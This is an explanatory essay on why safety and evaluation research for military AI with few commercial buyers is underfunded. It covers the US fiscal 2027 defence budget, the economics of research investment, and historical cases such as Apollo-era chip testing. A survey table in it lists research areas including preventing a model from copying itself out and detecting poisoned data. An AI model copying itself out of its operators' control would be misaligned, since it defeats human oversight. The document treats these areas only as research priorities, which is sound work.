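# Funding safety and evaluation research for military-relevant AI with few commercial buyers

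## Which AI capabilities have few commercial buyers, and who pays for their safety

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out targets in video, steer drones, sort radio signals and help commanders plan. Much of this software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds warships in satellite images can also count lorries for a logistics firm. Other capabilities have almost no civilian customers. Their sellers face a thin market, one with so few buyers that a seller cannot count on recovering its fixed development costs. Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony, as when one government is the only lawful customer.

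The software still gets built, because governments pay for weapons. The work more likely to go short is finding out how the software fails and making it fail less. DARPA, the advanced research agency of the US Department of Defense, has itself called this research underfunded. (The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" here means the same body under either name.)

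Four kinds of work are at issue, and a small drone that finds armoured vehicles with a camera and can attack them can illustrate each. Safety research is the study of why a system fails or causes unintended harm, and how to prevent it. For the drone, a team might study why the recognition model mistakes a snow-covered bus for a tank, and train it to flag uncertain identifications. Test and evaluation uses trials and analysis to establish what a system does, how often it fails and under what conditions. Testers would fly the drone over a range with real tanks, decoys and buses, in fog and under radio jamming, and count its mistakes.

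Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. A programme manager would combine the test counts with proof that the drone stays inside its assigned area. A commander might then accept the drone for use over open desert but not over a town. Countermeasure research produces tools that detect, block or limit the harm from a weapon or dangerous capability, such as radar software that distinguishes an enemy drone from a bird in time for a base to jam it.

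A government can fund one of these and neglect the rest. For example, a test may accurately show that a drone confuses buses with tanks one time in fifty, but someone still has to fund the research to reduce that error rate.

### Where the commercial buyers are missing

Armed forces are the only buyers of some AI systems, including automatic target recognition, drone swarms that coordinate without a pilot for each drone, and electronic warfare software that jams or deceives enemy radar. The extreme case is a nuclear warning aid, software that helps officers judge whether sensor readings show a missile attack. Only a handful of states could want one, and its developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on, only simulations and past false alarms. The Pentagon or an allied ministry pays for all of these systems, so it also has to pay for the safety work, either within each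 weapon's own programme or through separate research and test budgets.

Whether an AI system is military-only depends more on its use than on its underlying technique. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes GenAI.mil, a service that gives the whole department access to commercial models from American companies. When an official drafts a memo with such a model, civilian customers have already paid for much of its reliability. The same book lists the Maven Smart System, which supports commanders' decisions across the services. Civilian firms don't need software to help direct a joint military campaign, so they won't pay to learn how it behaves when an enemy feeds it false data.

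A different problem arises with abilities that nobody sells. A frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time) may be able to help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The developer did not set out to offer this ability, which comes with general competence in chemistry, biology and engineering. Since customers don't buy it, they don't pay to have it measured.

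The tests are also unusually hard for a company to run alone. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon design would work, an evaluator must already know what works, and for nuclear weapons that knowledge is a state secret. Much of the science in biology is published, but testers still need specialists who can tell a procedure that would work from one that only sounds plausible, and they cannot safely publish everything they find. Companies therefore pay for part of this testing, and governments supply part of the expertise. In the US, they work together mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), whose budget is tiny compared with the military sums below.

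A company's safeguards also do not necessarily carry over to copies of its model. At a Senate hearing in May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Chinese developers "distil" American models (train cheaper copies on the originals' answers) and remove the guard rails. He warned that others could then use the copies for cyber, biological or chemical weapons, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Michael was arguing about competition with China, and readers may discount his rhetoric, but the safeguards that the original developer paid for still do not bind whoever holds a copy.

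Governments are the main or only customers for some defences and verification tools. Airports and prisons would like to stop hostile drones, but US law lets few bodies outside government jam or shoot one down, so companies that build such equipment sell mostly to the state. Verification tools check whether a state is keeping a promise, for example whether a data centre is training a model above an agreed size, or whether a weapon still requires a person's approval before it fires. Governments need these tools only when they have an agreement or seriously want one, so there is almost no demand until talks begin, when it becomes urgent. That makes it hard to sustain a business, and almost as hard to sustain a research programme. The US counter-drone budget is billions of dollars, but the headline AI lines of the fiscal 2027 request include nothing for verifying agreements.

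### How US defence money gets from a request to a contract

In all these cases, governments are the customers or hold the necessary secrets, so budget procedure determines much of what gets studied. In the United States, the process starts when the President sends Congress a budget request, nominally around the first Monday in February, for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings on the request and each write a version of the National Defense Authorization Act. The two chambers must then agree on one text.

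That act sets policy and recommends sums but provides no budget authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the authorisation process explains. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that different committees write. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one. An AI testing programme can therefore be authorised and still have no money to spend.

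After an appropriation, officials can sign a contract. This creates what budget staff call an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. The government pays as the contractor delivers, sometimes years later. News reports often fail to distinguish between the amounts requested, appropriated, obligated and spent.

Congress usually passes defence funding late, so the Pentagon has begun all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years on stopgap laws called continuing resolutions, which mostly hold spending at the previous year's rate. These laws forbid new programmes and increases in production, according to *Defense Budget* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the 74 weapons programmes GAO surveyed, 36 reported delays or other schedule effects, but the sample was not representative, so the share may not hold for other programmes. The ban on new programmes matters more for AI safety work than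 these delays do, because a new line of testing has no previous year's funding to continue.

### Research money and procurement money

Congress also divides the money by purpose. Procurement money buys finished equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement, Congress normally provides the full price of each item in a single year, the Pentagon usually has three years to commit the money, and a major programme typically moves to procurement funding after an approval called Milestone C. Before then, a programme uses research, development, test and evaluation money, which Congress can provide in yearly instalments.

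The Pentagon's research budget covers much more than research. It has eight activities, numbered 6.1 to 6.8, and only the first three (basic research, applied research and advanced technology development) count as science and technology. Those three took $18.9 billion, or 13% of the total, in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research funding. The largest share, $51.8 billion, went to upgrading systems already in service or approved for full production. The office that oversees realistic testing of major weapons has its own account.

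This division suits a tank better than a recognition model. The military can develop a tank, test it, freeze the design and buy a thousand. It may retrain a recognition model every few months, and each new version can fail in new ways, so the model still needs testing long after the programme is supposed to have left research behind. The Congressional Research Service lists when to move from research to procurement money among the questions Congress may want to consider.

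The Pentagon has lately been stretching the research label to cover purchases. Its largest request for autonomous weapons, described below, is entirely research money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this by saying that the military would buy small batches in succession as the technology changed, and that research funds may lawfully buy items, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). His account of how drones develop is fair. But the same label covers about $24 billion for critical minerals in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), so a large research total is a poor guide to how much anyone will learn.

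### What the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the year that began on 1 October 2026, with $1.1 trillion to come through regular appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Military AI and autonomy depend heavily on the reconciliation money. The table shows requested amounts, with totals from the Overview Book. The regular column is the total minus the reconciliation money.

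| Requested for fiscal 2027 | Regular | Reconciliation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command systems | $12.5bn | $46.0bn | $58.5bn |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $14.8bn | $39.2bn | $54.0bn |
| Defence against drones and other uncrewed systems | $6.2bn | $14.4bn | $20.6bn |
| Sum | $33.5bn | $99.6bn | $133.1bn |

The sum is correct only if the three headings do not overlap. The reconciliation request also includes two smaller AI items worth $2.9 billion, and if the AI total already includes them, the regular share is a little lower. Either way, about three quarters of the money depended on a bill that Congress had not written.

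Several similar figures for drone funding mostly describe the same dollars. "Drone Dominance", the reconciliation request, is $53.6 billion, the sum of the $39.2 billion and $14.4 billion in the table. Adding $1 billion from the regular budget gives the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon sought for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and fields uncrewed systems and had received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was evidently rounding when he spoke in October of "about $50 billion" for autonomous and robotic systems. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) compares that figure with the $1.2 billion in the 2025 reconciliation law.

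The published figures do not show how much of this would pay for safety research or testing. Nearly four fifths of the money under the AI heading is for government-owned computing infrastructure. The line closest to research, $2.2 billion for "leading-edge" work on AI methods, does not separate work on capability from work on safety. The Overview Book also promises resources to evaluate AI tools and to "test and validate new autonomous systems to expedite delivery", but gives no amount.

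Drone Dominance has five parts: purchases ($16.9 billion), counter-drone systems ($14.4 billion), logistics ($13.5 billion), software that lets autonomous systems work together ($4.5 billion), and operators and training ($4.3 billion). Testing is combined with development in the software part, so Congress could approve the whole request without voting on a figure for safety. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon would neglect testing, since weapons programmes routinely include test costs in their own budgets.

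At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous functions in weapons, was keeping pace with DAWG's growth. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had appropriated none of the reconciliation money. In July House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for all defence spending, and the House adopted the accompanying $95 billion budget resolution by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). A budget resolution starts the reconciliation process but provides no funds. The Senate did not vote on one before the November elections, when Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. On 18 November the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, still called the package an "open question" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an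 "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year and would look for "different vehicles". Defense Daily interpreted this as acknowledging a likely dead end (*Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

Much of the resistance came from Republicans who wanted to spend more on defence. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, had argued in April that reconciliation gave officials longer to commit the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Republican appropriators in the Senate answered that progress on drones and munitions depends on steady annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also noted that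 stopgap funding laws do not extend reconciliation programmes, and that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported.

The senators seem to have the stronger argument when it comes to safety work. One-time funding can buy many drones, but they need testing again after every software update, and test staff must be paid every year.

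The senators' draft, published in November, would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. Little of that is for autonomy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force that defends against small drones. The $3 billion is about 13 times what DAWG received in fiscal 2026 but less than 6% of what the Pentagon sought for it through reconciliation.

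Neither that draft nor any other full-year spending bill had become law. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, and a stopgap was due to expire on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The authorisation act was also unfinished. The White House was already preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027, with exceptions including submarines, munitions and missile defence, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

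Unless negotiators add an exception for DAWG, it would spend half the fiscal year at close to its old rate of $225.9 million a year. ExecutiveGov reported that Michael has said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones if Congress refuses the reconciliation money.

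## Why sellers underfund this research

Economists have argued since about 1960 that companies do less research than society would want, even in industries where they routinely fund it themselves and sell the results. The budget process does not stop a company from finding out at its own expense why a drone mistakes buses for tanks, then selling the fix to the Pentagon. But most of the economists' reasons apply more strongly when the only customer is a government.

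### Findings are hard to sell

The standard account comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats research as the production of information. Information costs very little to copy, so its first buyer can pass it on and ruin the seller's market. Patents only partly solve this problem. In Arrow's example, a firm learns through elaborate tests that a metal resists heat. To collect the full reward for that finding, the firm would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance and everyone who tested similar metals because of the result.

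Many safety findings are what economists call public goods, because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the producer cannot easily keep non-payers out. Suppose a team discovers that recognition models confuse buses with tanks when snow hides the wheels, and that a few thousand thermal images fix the problem. Once one customer knows this, the team's rivals can all collect their own thermal images. The benefit to people who did not pay is called a spillover.

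Richard Nelson had made a similar argument about basic science in 1959, and Arrow cited it. Society gains most from a finding when everyone can use it freely, but a firm has the most reason to pay for research when it can keep others from using the result. Research can also fail, and a firm can't properly insure against failure, because a guaranteed payout would weaken its motive to succeed. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, with the largest shortfall in the most basic research.

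Governments can counter this underfunding in two basic ways, by subsidising research or by strengthening property rights over the results (Garber and Romer, *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*). Property rights do less for military tools than for medicines, because a patent keeps rivals from copying a product but doesn't add customers. Similarly, a classified test result is unlikely to reach competitors, but its owner can't offer it to anyone who lacks a clearance.

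### Counting the buyers

*The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), a literature survey, found that invention follows perceived profit. For software, profit depends heavily on the number of customers because nearly all the cost comes before the first sale.

In 2004, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated the effect of market size on drug development. They used changes in the age structure of the American population to predict which drug categories would gain customers, and found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs in that category. Demographic change makes a good test because drugs in development have little effect on the size of an age group. I would not apply the 4% figure to AI testing tools, which lack the drug market's patents and insurers, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

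A simple rule puts these points together. A seller invests if

p × s × N × v > F

where p is the chance that the research succeeds, s is the share of the tool's value that the seller captures in its price, N is the number of buyers, v is what the tool is worth to each of them, and F is the fixed cost. The left side is the seller's expected revenue.

Suppose a tool that predicts when a recognition model will fail in bad weather costs $20 million to develop and has an even chance of success. Each buyer would gain $4 million from the tool, and the seller can charge half of that. The seller's expected revenue is therefore $1 million per potential buyer (0.5 × 0.5 × $4 million), so it needs 20 potential buyers to break even. There might well be 20 among carmakers, insurers and logistics firms.

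Now suppose that the tool predicts when a model will miss camouflaged armour under radar jamming. Only one military wants it, and values it at $60 million. The seller expects to earn 0.5 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $15 million, $5 million less than the cost. The seller therefore doesn't build the tool, although its expected value is $30 million, and the world is an expected $10 million worse off.

If an allied defence ministry valued the tool equally, expected revenue would rise to $30 million, enough to justify the research. Export restrictions and classification can block such sales, so they affect how much safety research a company will finance as well as who gets the weapons.

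### When the only buyer can wait

The example assumes that the seller keeps half of the tool's value, but a single buyer may not pay that much. The seller has to recover $20 million to justify development. Once it has spent that money, though, an extra copy costs almost nothing, so it would rather accept $5 million than get nothing. A military that knows nobody else can lawfully buy the tool may offer only $5 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A seller who foresees that price expects only $2.5 million from the project and never starts.

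Once the research is done, a buyer may push for a low price without acting in bad faith. Officials have a duty to get a good price, and the person who signs the purchase may never have met the person who encouraged the research. The Pentagon's need for sellers in later years does restrain it, and a seller has bargaining power if the need is urgent and no rival has a working tool.

The government can close the $5 million gap in the example before work begins. One option is push funding, which pays for research whether or not it succeeds. A $5 million grant cuts the seller's cost to $15 million, which equals its expected revenue. The other option is pull funding, which pays only for a result. Guaranteeing a price of $40 million for a working tool, instead of $30 million, raises expected revenue to $20 million. The government has a 50% chance of paying the extra $10 million, so this option also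 costs it an expected $5 million.

Militaries also often use cost-plus contracts, in which the buyer pays whatever the work costs plus a fee. The table sets the fee at zero to keep the comparison simple.

| Arrangement | Government pays if the tool works | Government pays if it fails | Seller's result if it works | Seller's result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support, $30m price | $30m | $0 | +$10m | −$20m |
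| $5m grant, $30m price | $35m | $5m | +$15m | −$15m |
| Guaranteed $40m price | $40m | $0 | +$20m | −$20m |
| Cost-plus, no fee | $20m | $20m | $0 | $0 |

With any of the three kinds of support, the government expects to pay $20 million and get $30 million in value, and the seller expects to break even. A real seller would want a small profit. The three kinds differ in who loses money when the research fails.

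Arrow described a cost-plus contract as a fixed price combined with insurance against costs, and thought the government could bear such risks better than firms could. But insurance weakens the seller's incentive to work carefully. If less careful work cuts the chance of success from 50% to 30%, the government still pays $20 million, but the expected value falls to $18 million. Under the guaranteed price, the seller would bear the loss from its own carelessness. It would also have to find $20 million in advance and survive losing it, which is easier for a large contractor than for a small testing company.

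A guaranteed price solves the hold-up problem only if the government cannot renegotiate once the tool exists. Governments have made such binding commitments for some vaccines, but the Pentagon would have to do so while relying on annual appropriations, which Congress usually passes late.

### Harm to outsiders and quality that nobody can see

In the rule, v is the value to the buyer, but a safer system also benefits people who took no part in the sale. If a drone attacks a bus, the passengers suffer the worst harm. A military has legal, political and moral reasons to avoid this, so its v includes part of the harm, though probably a smaller part when the passengers are foreigners.

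The gap between private and social cost can be wider for AI companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The report adds that countries may likewise hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow them down if they think others will not adopt them.

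Buyers also have to be able to recognise a safer product before they will pay more for it. Arrow pointed out that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. AI systems pose a similar problem. Suppose two vendors each claim that their recognition model is right 98% of the time, but only one of them tested in snow. A military that can't tell which one did will not pay extra for the careful vendor's work, so that vendor can't recover the cost of the testing.

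A common set of trials would solve this, but somebody has to pay for them. When the Federation of American Scientists published *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Pentagon lacked standardised and comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. The memo warned that the Pentagon might therefore buy models that underperform and then need costly contract revisions.

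Selling tests privately runs into the public-good problem again. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a company that produces benchmarks, the standard tasks on which people compare AI models. Everyone who relies on the scores gains from a valid benchmark, but the producer captures only a fraction of that gain. It would be best for society to keep improving the benchmark until another dollar of work added only a dollar of value. The producer stops earlier. For example, if it captures 40 cents of each dollar of value, it stops when another dollar of work would add less than $2.50. This result follows almost directly from assuming that the fraction is below one, so the model makes the argument precise but adds no evidence for it.

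A test item can distinguish two models only if its difficulty is near the limit of what they can do, so benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction. Replacement items have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. The cost F in the investment rule therefore recurs and grows with each generation of models.

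### The safety work that commercial customers pay for

Commercial customers pay for some of the same research, so the argument so far somewhat overstates the problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety spending is often hard to separate from spending on quality. For example, banks avoid using language models for core work because the models sometimes present invented claims as fact, and a firm that fixed this would win a great deal of business. Competition should therefore lead firms to fund work on reducing frequent accidents that cost customers money.

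Trout doesn't expect competition to make companies work on preventing rare catastrophes, because reducing a small and uncertain risk gives a company no dependable advantage over its rivals. He cites news reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither measures what companies spend. Trout also recommends compulsory insurance and works for a firm that insures AI. Still, his reasoning about rare risks seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on the survey.

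Customers differ in how much safety they ask for. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares four markets. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease based it on published material and dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, officials and safety experts. They offer scenarios for discussion and make no causal claims.

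Among private customers, businesses demand the most safety. A company that runs critical infrastructure risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if an AI system disrupts its work, so its lawyers and security staff vet what it buys. Gertz and Kilcrease report that industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest market, and they think competition for these customers could raise standards, with some benefit to national security. But businesses struggle to identify the safer product. Developers write model cards, which describe a new model's properties, mainly for technical readers and in no common format. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't quantify the risk.

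Consumers are likely to ask for less of this research, because they may worry about theft of their own data but care little whether the product they use makes large cyberattacks easier. A company that keeps a model for internal use has no outside customers for it, so outsiders may learn little about the model's faults.

According to the CNAS paper, governments should be the most demanding customers because military users have no tolerance for unpredictable systems and a state bears more of the losses from a catastrophe than any private buyer does. Governments can also write safety requirements into their contracts, and other buyers may then adopt those requirements. But a government can press companies to loosen their safeguards against misuse, and the paper gives the contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic as an example.

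This complicates any plan that relies on military demand. A military will readily pay for a system that hits the target the commander chose, but it has less reason to pay for research into how a system should respond to an unlawful order. Strong demand also does not guarantee supply. In the worked example, the buyer wanted the tool badly and the seller was still $5 million short.

Publication counts give a rough view of what companies choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers covered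 risks in use, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation or false statements by models.

These figures show that companies publish a larger share of safety work than universities do, so the commercial incentive is real. But companies also neglect risks in fields with plenty of paying customers, which suggests that a thin market isn't the only cause of neglect. Universities, which have no products to protect, managed only 6% on the same risks. Papers are an imperfect measure, however, because companies keep some research private.

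AI companies test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, though no customer pays them to, which is a clearer counterexample to the investment rule. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Reputation, fear of regulation and the convictions of staff, which the rule omits, presumably account for some of this. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and there is little evidence on how well they work. The frameworks deal mainly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and none of the frameworks compared in the report lists the failure of a military system in the field.

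Firms may also pay for safety together. American nuclear power companies did so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one operator's carelessness could ruin them all. They founded an institute that inspects plants, and the industry's own insurer requires membership. Trout offers this as a model for AI but stresses that a federal regulator able to revoke licences backed the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is still very far from resembling that institute.

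Commercial spending probably stops helping military AI around the point where research has to deal with deliberate deception or secrecy. Carmakers pay for vision models that work in fog, and a drone maker can build on the result. But civilian customers rarely face an opponent who disguises a tank as a bus, and they don't need trials against classified sensors. When a commercial language model helps choose targets, some of its general reliability carries over, but somebody still has to measure how often it picks the wrong ones.

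### What $10 million would buy

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which research is worth public or charitable funding. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents came from universities and half from industry or non-profit organisations, and they rated only the areas they knew.

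Survey respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, leaving out 29 areas that had too few ratings.

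All but one of the respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, with 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, and tests of hacking ability ranked fifth. So the researchers thought a modest sum would advance tests that have no commercial customers. Ten million dollars is less than 0.02% of what the Pentagon requested for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027.

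That second place depends on three respondents, and the order of the top few areas means very little. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own fields. Only one respondent gave a government body as their main employer. The questions were about language models in general, so the scores aren't direct evidence about drones or targeting software.

Nine areas scored at least 4 for importance and well below that for tractability (the survey's own summary counts eight).

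| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can reach a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
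| Isolating the computers that run a model | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Training stronger models with help from weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

Six of the nine are security engineering, and O'Brien and colleagues think the whole group needs larger programmes lasting several years. In the investment rule, F is high. Developers have a private reason to protect their model weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), since a thief could use them to compete. But they will tend to buy protection against the thieves they expect to lose money to. Protection against a foreign intelligence service costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Vendors of high-security computers were once in a similar position, with the government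 as almost their only customer, and several left the market.

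## How technology and safety practice have passed between military and civilian use

A product that only the government buys at first can later sell to commercial buyers too. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and their connections on a single piece of material, usually silicon. In 1962 US federal agencies bought every integrated circuit that American firms shipped. By 1968 they bought 37% of a market 78 times as large. Some of the testing that the first military and space buyers demanded became routine in the industry.

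Other military technology has reached civilians by different routes. The US Navy's choice of submarine reactor shaped the nuclear power industry, and government wind tunnels served the designers of both bombers and airliners. Commercial AI models are now moving from civilian to military use.

### Chips for a missile and a Moon landing

By the late 1950s, military electronics were failing too often because each new system had more parts and joints that could break. The B-58 bomber carried about twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War. According to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official account from the mid-1960s, the Air Force wanted devices that were much smaller than existing parts and at least ten times as reliable.

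The Pentagon deserves less credit for inventing the chip than for what came next. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a practical way to manufacture chips in 1959. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the chip industry, the Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different approach at the time, none of which was Kilby's or Noyce's.

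The government's larger contribution was to buy the chips. They were expensive, and IBM, then the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against them for its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer. The Air Force chose them for Minuteman II, a nuclear missile that had to fly farther than its predecessor without losing payload or reliability. Its engineers shrank the guidance electronics rather than develop a new propellant at great expense.

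The Apollo computers needed 200,000 Fairchild integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Texas Instruments won a contract to design 13 custom circuits for the Minuteman missile, and by 1965 the missile program had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer. The shipments and government shares in the table come from Slomovic (the shares for 1962 to 1964 are estimates), and the average prices come from economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry.

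| Year | US chip shipments | Share bought by US government | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16m | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41m | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79m | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148m | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228m | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312m | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing the value of shipments by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Slomovic, drawing on the economist Richard Levin, explains that the early orders helped because high prices for the first units justified the initial investment, and large orders gave factories the practice that brought costs down. Progress payments gave companies cash before delivery. The government also wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies. In terms of the previous section's investment rule, the government paid much of the fixed cost F while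 the number of buyers N was still close to one.

The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer made reliability testing part of buying its circuits. It built all the computer's logic from one simple type of circuit, a NOR gate, so its engineers handled enough copies to learn how the gate failed. *The Application of Failure Analysis in Procuring and Screening of Integrated Circuits* (Hanley, Partridge and Hall, 1965) describes the procedure. Gates arrived in lots of up to 5,000, and each one went through temperature swings between −65°C and 150°C, leak checks, a week of baking, a spin at 20,000 times gravity and a week of continuous operation. Technicians also opened a sample to inspect the insides.

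The engineers then sorted the failures by how well the tests could catch them. If the tests reliably exposed a defect, the team could discard the bad gates and keep the rest of the lot. Slow corrosion of the metal connections was more worrying because a short test would catch it only occasionally. If a few gates were corroded, many that passed probably had the same flaw. The team set stricter limits for such defects and could reject the whole lot.

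By October 1964 one supplier's gates had run without a failure, while another's had failed 26 times. By August 1965 the team had estimated the best supplier's failure rate at 0.0018% per thousand hours, with 90% confidence. At that rate, a computer with 5,000 gates would have one fail about every 11,000 hours, or 15 months of continuous running.

Test results from the same supplier also went out of date quickly. Its production line shut down between June and October 1964, when nobody was buying the gate, and the lots made after the restart had a new mixture of defects. The team accepted those lots by waiver because it was not yet sure where to set the limits, and gates from several of them later failed. Retraining an AI model can likewise make earlier test results out of date.

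Hanley and colleagues found that rejecting lots in this way added about as much to a manufacturer's costs as a standard round of sample testing. They presented the whole procedure and its specifications at a conference in Chicago, but identified the suppliers only as A, B and C.

A month after the first Moon landing, *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws* (Speer, 1969) reported what suppliers thought they had learned from Apollo. Gordon Russell, a Fairchild sales manager, said the program had taught the company a great deal about reliability. Fairchild had begun inspecting the inside of each circuit before sealing it, and could trace a production lot back to its wafers. Bert Stelzer of Motorola said the work had needed no major innovation in manufacturing, and that the problem was to establish how reliable the parts already were. Both men were selling chips and had just contributed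 to a successful landing, so they had reason to describe the experience favorably.

Russell complained that the contractor Raytheon tested some of Fairchild's transistors and could return entire lots, which left Fairchild knowing less about its own process. Fairchild also needed separate production lines to meet Apollo's standards, so ordinary customers did not automatically get the same care. In 1968 the Pentagon issued a common set of test methods for microcircuits, MIL-STD-883, and any customer willing to pay could then ask for parts that met it. The practice spread because a large buyer had demanded it and paid to develop it. The Pentagon's evaluation criteria for secure computers have a comparable history, and seismology gained from research into detecting nuclear tests.

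### A submarine reactor on land

A military design adopted for civilian use can also carry risks that its first buyer did not have to consider. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, chose this design for submarines because it was compact and engineers already knew how to handle water.

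When the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian plant quickly, Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up less than four years after construction began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*. Milton Shaw, who led the work, became director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1964, and private companies extended the Navy's design.

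In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, but light-water reactors prevailed for reasons largely unrelated to the technology, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The economist Robin Cowan gave the standard explanation in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Reactors become cheaper and more dependable as builders gain experience, so the design with the most early orders improves fastest and wins the next order, whether or not it would have been the best in the long run.

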